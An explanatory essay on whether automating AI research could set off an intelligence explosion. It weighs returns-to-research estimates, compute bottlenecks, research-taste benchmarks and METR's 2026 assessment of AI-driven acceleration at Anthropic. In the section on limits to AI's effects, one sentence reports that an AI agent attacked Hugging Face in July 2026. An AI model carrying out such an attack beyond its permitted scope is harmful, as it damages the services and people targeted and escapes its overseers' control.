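Optimization power is the design effort applied to making a machine more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If a machine of intelligence I supplies optimization power in proportion to I, and recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom instead assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and becomes infinite after 18 months. In the standard model, the exponent is 2 − 1/r, which reaches 2 only if r is infinite, so Bostrom in effect assumed that returns don't diminish at all.

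Bostrom argued from history that if computer capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since chip research needed eighteen times as much by the end of the period. Capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

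These objections defeat Bostrom's argument, but Thorstad goes too far when he concludes that recalcitrance for chips rose. It rose eighteenfold per doubling, but Bostrom's formula measures it per unit. By 2014 the industry was putting in eighteen times the effort and adding millions of times as many transistors to a chip every two years, so each transistor took far less effort than before. Whether recalcitrance rose for intelligence depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks in which exponentially growing compute brought only steady gains. On that scale recalcitrance did rise, but a steady gain in chess rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

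An explosion doesn't require Bostrom's assumption, because any r above 1 produces acceleration in the standard model. That model also doesn't need a scale of intelligence, since it measures software by the research it can do. If AI systems did the work of a thousand times as many researchers, progress could be very rapid whether or not they counted as a thousand times as intelligent.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a related reply. They distinguish a strong version of the claim Thorstad criticizes from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad is right that predicting that decades of accelerating growth will take AI far beyond people requires extraordinary evidence, but predicting several years of AI progress within a single year requires much less. Because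 field estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, neither yes nor no should be the default answer.

### Can the data settle it?

Better statistics alone probably won't give a reliable r, because both halves of the calculation have problems. Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of effort, partly because ideas spread between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network. Language models depend on this design, which was heavily inspired by work on image recognition. Counting only language researchers leaves that work out, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research that the company uses. Including academics might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies.

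Efficiency is also hard to measure, and according to Tadepalli, published rates of efficiency progress differ by as much as a factor of ten. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, which is one doubling every nine months. If effort grew at the same rate, replacing six months with nine would lower r by a third, enough to bring an estimate of 1.4 below 1.

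Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms may actually come from better training data, and much of the rest from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Suppose a new network design cuts the compute needed for a small training run by half and the compute needed for a large one by nine-tenths. As companies buy more chips and train larger models, the measured gain grows from 2-fold to 10-fold, even if researchers discover nothing new. A study that attributes the whole gain to researchers will overestimate what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of compute.

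The same problem affects the longer record. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, and Epoch AI thinks one reason may be that faster computers let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, past values of r partly reflect growth in compute. In one simple version of Ho and Whitfill's model, holding the compute for experiments constant cuts every estimate of r to a third of its original value, which puts them all below 1.

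An estimate of r that is accurate for human researchers might not apply to AI systems. Economists developed the model behind r for a world in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold in a few years. The model also puts no limit on how much research can go on at once. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

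Copies of an AI system may also differ from human colleagues. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected that running two identical AI systems is not like hiring two researchers with different ideas and training. One of the paper's authors replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain, have new ideas and work on several tasks in parallel, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. The reader agreed that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. A company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots, and science advances through disagreement between different people. The first few copies would probably be worth more than new employees, but we can't infer from past hiring whether the millionth would be.

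Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much each improved the software. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and past growth in compute would matter less. But a full test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organizations can afford.

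## Could compute, experience or human judgement hold the process back?

In the standard model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But some parts of research may take just as long however many researchers a company has. Experiments have to run on a limited number of chips, some lessons come only from watching what happens in the world, and somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running.

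Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can speed up 90 days of the work, but the other 10 go to something it can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days (9 + 10), so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, 10 days would remain, so the whole project can go at most ten times as fast.

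A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, which many people would call an explosion. The limit can also rise, because in Tadepalli's model the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI systems become more capable. If the 10 slow days became 5, the limit would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

### Can labor replace compute?

Cunningham and colleagues list three uses of compute that could each hold AI research back: running experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the next model. Most of the debate concerns experiments. Let L be research labor, from people and AI systems together, and K the compute available for experiments. One simple formula for the research they produce is

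2LK / (L + K)

If compute (K) stays at 1, one unit of labor gives an output of 1, three units give 1.5, nine give 1.8 and ninety-nine give 1.98. Output never passes 2, however much labor a company adds. If compute doubles along with labor, output doubles too.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes its ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In the formula above, the elasticity is 0.5, so if wages rose fourfold and the price of compute stayed the same, the company would use only twice as much compute per researcher.

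The table shows how much research a company could do at three elasticities, with compute fixed at 1 and equal weight on the two inputs.

| Research labor | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The fixed supply of compute sets a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion driven by software alone. If the elasticity is above 1, r, the returns to research, must still be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research effort, so a share of one-third requires an r above 3. If the elasticity is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get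 easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labor can easily replace each other.

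But the models also grew. Suppose a company's largest training run takes 100 units of compute, and it has another 100 for research, enough for one full-scale experiment. If both numbers rise to 1,000, the company has ten times the research compute but can still run only one. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies had not replaced experiments with people. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

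A serious weakness of the second estimate is its assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Once the calculation adjusts for training compute, prices can therefore explain only changes in the number of employees, so the result provides little evidence about experiments. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

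The first estimate is also shaky. In a later comment, Whitfill considered that better algorithms might let the same chips do more useful experiments, in which case research compute had been getting cheaper even faster than the study assumed. Allowing for this lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is just below the threshold, but it would limit research much less than an elasticity of 0.5. With equal weights, a thousand times as much labor would raise research output about 15-fold, and no amount of labor could raise it more than about 270-fold.

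If better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, the same hardware can run more of them. Doubling efficiency would then double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they could run, so output would double no matter how easily one can substitute for the other. This fails only if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

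Four months before these estimates, Davidson had addressed the general objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ranking it among the strongest objections to a software explosion. The main estimate available to him came from factories, as Whitfill and Wu pointed out in the forum version of their paper, *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*. Forethought replies that abundant AI labor would get more out of the same chips. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI systems could design experiments better, run them at smaller scales, and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better harnesses. The interviews suggested that AI progress might go between 2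 and 20 times as fast, a range that includes both a useful boost and an explosion.

A reader of Davidson's note on the Alignment Forum raised a different problem. A formula like 2LK/(L + K) limits output to twice today's level only if labor and compute are in balance today. If labor is so scarce that L is 0.01 while K is 1, output is about 0.02, and more labor could raise it a hundredfold. The reader imagined a world with all of today's compute but only one slow researcher, Bob. Someone who assumed that labor and compute were in balance there would wrongly conclude that billions of superintelligences could hardly improve on Bob.

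The elasticity could also change during an explosion. Whitfill suggests that if it fell below 1, progress might accelerate for a while and then slow down.

### A world bigger than any agent

More chips wouldn't help with lessons that come only from experience. Under Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent. Sutton called this obvious in his interview with Sequoia Capital, because the world contains many other agents. No agent can store a complete description of the world or work out the perfect action, so it has to rely on approximations that suit the part of the world it is in. It also has to keep learning, because it will move to other parts and things will change.

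Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve. One reason, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more compute also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to learn. The paper contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same picture of reality. If this hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a wide enough range of simulations could act well in the real world immediately.

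The greenhouse agent shows why the difference matters for speed. Suppose it wants to find better ways to grow tomatoes, and each crop takes four months. With 1,000 greenhouses, copies of the agent can try 1,000 methods at once and adopt the best, so each improvement can be larger. But if each improvement builds on the results of the last crop, twenty improvements still take 80 months, however many greenhouses there are.

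An accurate simulation could replace some real-world experience. Sutton's interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies train their systems largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations, compare them with real driving and correct them repeatedly. Sutton added that no simulation captures how a robot's motors will wear out or what other people are thinking. Javed sees a role for simulators, but wants agents to build their own from experience so that they can correct the errors themselves.

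Sutton also calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, meaning training material that a program generates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described some evidence against him, from a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training language models than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Javed would answer that people still decided which data was good. Patel thinks AI could make those decisions too, because the people who made them were machine learning researchers with no special knowledge of other subjects.

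Copying could also speed up learning from experience. Sutton expects future robots to begin as copies of a trained agent and keep learning from there. A thousand copies could gather a thousand days of experience every day. Each copy would learn different things, however, and an agent that combined them all would have to absorb many new lessons at once without losing old ones. Oak Lab hasn't yet solved an easier version of this problem.

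The big world hypothesis implies tighter limits on what an agent can know than on how well it can learn. An agent that works on training code gets its experience from running programs, which takes much less time than growing tomatoes, so it might become a far better learner without finding out anything new about greenhouses. Even so, no agent can hold a complete model of a successor as complex as itself. It has to build the successor and test it, and if the successor's job is to manage a greenhouse for a year, a full test takes a year.

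### Can AI systems judge research?

Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them. This ability is usually called research taste. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, choosing how to solve it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to tactical taste. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research tasks. The tasks are secret, but an unused one was to pick the best tenth of a large collection of raw web text in nine languages for training a small model. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task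 was the standard.

If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. In the formula for labor and compute, this is like having 2.3 units of compute instead of 1, which raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4.6.

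The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, which don't depend on how quickly a model reached them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models are rapidly getting faster at matching an expert's result, but they are surpassing it at a much slower rate.

In a sample of 540 final submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a component that was new to the research literature. This doesn't set the models apart from the experts, who invented nothing either. Almost three-quarters of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most of the models' better ones. The models' clearest weakness was in accounting for chance. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that variation,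 while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

In one test of whether labor can replace compute, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. The model then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, for 53 percent more money. The interval around the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

They also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, because real research rarely comes with a reliable score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version, so their scores might have fallen too.

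Better research taste could close the gap Cunningham and colleagues found between the current feedback and the level at which it would sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a laboratory run entirely by AI, the improvement in taste they measured would close the gap under most plausible assumptions about how much progress speeds up when researchers improve. If a third of research spending still went to people, the improvement would close the gap under only the more favorable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. Both results assume that taste improves as fast in research on thousands of chips as in research on one.

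TasteVal gives each model the problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to strategic taste. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that experienced researchers would choose correctly in 77 percent of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60 percent, or about 55 pairs. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. The lowest score was about 41 percent, which is no better than chance.

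This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because nobody carried out the proposals. The answer scored as correct is the one the researchers preferred, so a model loses points for disagreeing with them even when it is right. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers agreed with each other more often than chance only after talking through their disagreements, which the models could not do. The reply conceded both points.

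The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, a model learns from each experiment before it chooses the next, so it can recover from a bad guess, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a whole project in advance. Choosing the wrong project can also waste much more time, since the mistake may take months to discover. If AI systems become excellent at running projects but people still have to choose them, that choice could become the slow tenth of the work that holds back the rest.

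### Naam's case and the replies

In September 2026 the futurist Naam estimated from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, later summarized its argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that progress had not yet shown any sign of accelerating. He also argues that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up, and faster progress requires exponentially more money and compute.

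Later evidence goes against the last point. METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, mostly because of AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration, along with a rise in the cost of each unit of progress. The rising cost supports Naam's point about resources.

The size of the shortfall is also disputed. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to close it. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data.

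In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. He would be right about work in which each step depends on the one before, because extra copies help much less with that than with many separate problems.

Patel makes the opposite case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Within a few years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Critics reply that it still doesn't ask deep new questions. Patel answers that AI companies hardly need it to, because they care whether a method works, not whether it leads to a beautiful theory. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its main ingredient already existed, and an AI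 researcher he knows argues that someone could have put the design together two years sooner. TasteVal partly supports this view of research, since most of the experts' submissions combined known parts.

Cindy Wu, a machine learning researcher, objected that improving a score is easier than defining one that captures general ability and that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that several already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are good measures of some abilities, but Opus 5.0 did worse when it had no score to work with, which suggests that Wu's objection still has merit.

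Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Patel's reply also applies here, because an AI company can profit from a better training method even if no reviewer would find it interesting. But someone at the company still has to decide which kinds of improvement to look for.

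Narayanan expects people to keep that role. He argues that AI can take over any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. As a precedent, he points to companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster than before. He also thinks this bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, but a company could remove it if it was willing to trade that control for speed.

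### Limits on AI and limits on its effects

In their main argument, Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how quickly people and organizations adapt than on what AI can do. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They don't treat this delay as permanent, and ask which rules and methods would have to change to make testing faster.

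Slow clinical trials are a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would quickly cure most diseases, but they don't cast doubt on the explosion itself. If an AI system designed a hundred promising drugs in a week, patients might wait a decade for the first of them, but that delay wouldn't stop the system from improving its own training code the following week.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer geohot, whose company makes electronic hardware, writes that a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat and a chip takes three months to make, and that the speed of human thought generally limits neither. Such delays slow the spread of robots and gadgets. If AI research also runs short of compute, they slow AI itself, because a company can't add compute faster than factories can make and deliver chips. Slow adoption can have a similar effect, since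 companies that earn less from AI have less to spend on the next round of chips and experiments.

Other effects don't depend on society adapting first. For example, the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need a hospital, regulator or customer to adopt it.

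## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. A few days later, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because doing tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up research, or gains in capability, by the same amount.

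### From faster tasks to faster progress

Imagine a researcher who tests one idea a week, spending one day writing the code and four running the experiment and studying the results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, each test still takes just over four days, so the researcher tests about 22 percent more ideas. Suppose half of all gains in capability come from research and half from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up. Capability then grows only 11 percent faster.

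Anthropic's real figures also shrink on the way from tasks to capability.

| What someone measured at Anthropic | When | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code after a model has rewritten it | April 2026 | about 52-fold |
| Staff's impression of their own speed | October 2026 | about 12-fold |
| Code merged per engineer | April to June 2026 | 8-fold |
| Growth of capability on well-specified tasks | October 2026 | about 2-fold |

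The top figure comes from a test in which Anthropic has each new model speed up a piece of code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times the original speed eleven months later. The test covers one small task with a clear score. The staff polls are weaker evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

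Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the rise would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

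Survey respondents may also disagree about what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a precise definition. A company has a fourfold gain if it would be as happy to keep AI as to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely for Mythos. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR said the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

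### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, and their combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but they didn't try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

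The main public evidence is a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Single benchmarks are a poor guide to long-run progress, because models soon solve nearly every question. The index therefore combines many of them with a statistical method called item response theory. In a common version of the method, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

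Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 units higher succeeds 88 percent of the time. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives each model one score, even if no two models took the same tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

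METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

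Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast", partly because of evidence they couldn't publish. They said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

Alternatively, a single unusually strong model could have created the appearance of a trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, might belong to a new and larger class of model, in which case the jump could be temporary. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this reading is defensible if one looks only at public models, but not if one includes unreleased models, whose scores continue the steeper trend. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

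METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

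### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details but agreed that they make METR's work harder to check.

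Readers can see the range of 1.1 to 2.9 and judge how much weight "about twice" deserves. They can't evaluate the finding on bottlenecks in the same way, because they have the conclusion without the analysis, and that finding matters more for an intelligence explosion. METR's access gives its judgment some authority, but METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

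Anthropic's public risk report in August already left out important information. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

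A factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate used in the policy.

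### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Cotra argues that if AI is the main cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each supplies one doubling a year. To go from two doublings a year to four without faster growth in compute, methods must supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods initially supplied two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

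Research also needs experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments doesn't change, output grows with the square root of labor. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly 10 times the labor. That means every researcher would get ten working days for each calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

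This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The polls were informal, and the square in Cotra's calculation is only valid if the compute for experiments stays the same.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training, which is separate from the compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

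labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its experiment compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, so AI gets 55 percent of the 80 percent that METR assigned to it, or 44 percent of the total. Experiment compute gets 36 percent, and other causes keep the remaining 20 percent.

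One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits this account. But Tadepalli assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more of it, even though chips that run experiments can't also serve customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute and AI deserves more of the credit. One could also credit AI with the whole gain, because without it the company would have had less reason to run so many experiments. But if almost half of AI's apparent contribution needed more chips, that part can't keep growing on a fixed set of computers, as a software explosion would require.

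### Straight lines or curves?

METR compared two periods at one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether AI progress more broadly fits an accelerating curve better than a straight line. It used four measures: Epoch's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a machine learning test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code.

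Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, two separate straight lines, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked it against the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process.

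Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up since 2023. But two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted that progress best. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single straight line, perhaps because companies hadn't trained their models to work with so few attempts and no tools.

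Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating. Epoch AI's result doesn't rule that out, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. The result also suggests that part of the difference between the two periods in METR's estimate could reflect the arrival of reasoning models, since METR's baseline began in March 2024, before they appeared.

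Kwa, West and colleagues defined a model's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take these people two hours, and its own working time may be shorter or longer. In METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

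Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold under METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. But *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated the tenfold pace early in 2026, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. By November the slowdown had not yet arrived, but the growth rate had not clearly risen either, so growth was still steadily exponential and very fast.

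The results were weaker where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue, because the result may take months and may never be clear. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weaker results and welcomed the move toward more creative tests.

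### What AI does inside the companies

Benchmarks show what AI can do under test conditions, and AI companies have also begun to report how much of their research AI does. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, cites two of these reports in its summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

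The rise from 1 to 26 percent is large, but GovAI doesn't explain how Anthropic counted the work. Suppose AI does 26 of every 100 tasks, each of which would take a person an hour, and the other 74 take people eight hours each. AI then does 26 percent of the tasks but only about 4 percent of the hours of work. Even a share measured in hours wouldn't show whether AI did the most important work. OpenAI's "routinely" is also vague, since it doesn't specify how often AI succeeded or how much people helped.

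In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses more detailed data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's abilities. He looks at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks are 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from inside Google. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's report of days-long tasks, because a system can finish many long tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of them.

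A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend as the benchmarks, it would lag them by about 18 months, so the gap alone would delay the automation of research but not prevent it. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

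### Is the speed-up itself growing?

AI research could be moving twice as fast whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1. The doubling could be a permanent gain from better tools, a temporary boost or the start of an intelligence explosion, depending on whether the pace then holds steady, falls back or keeps rising.

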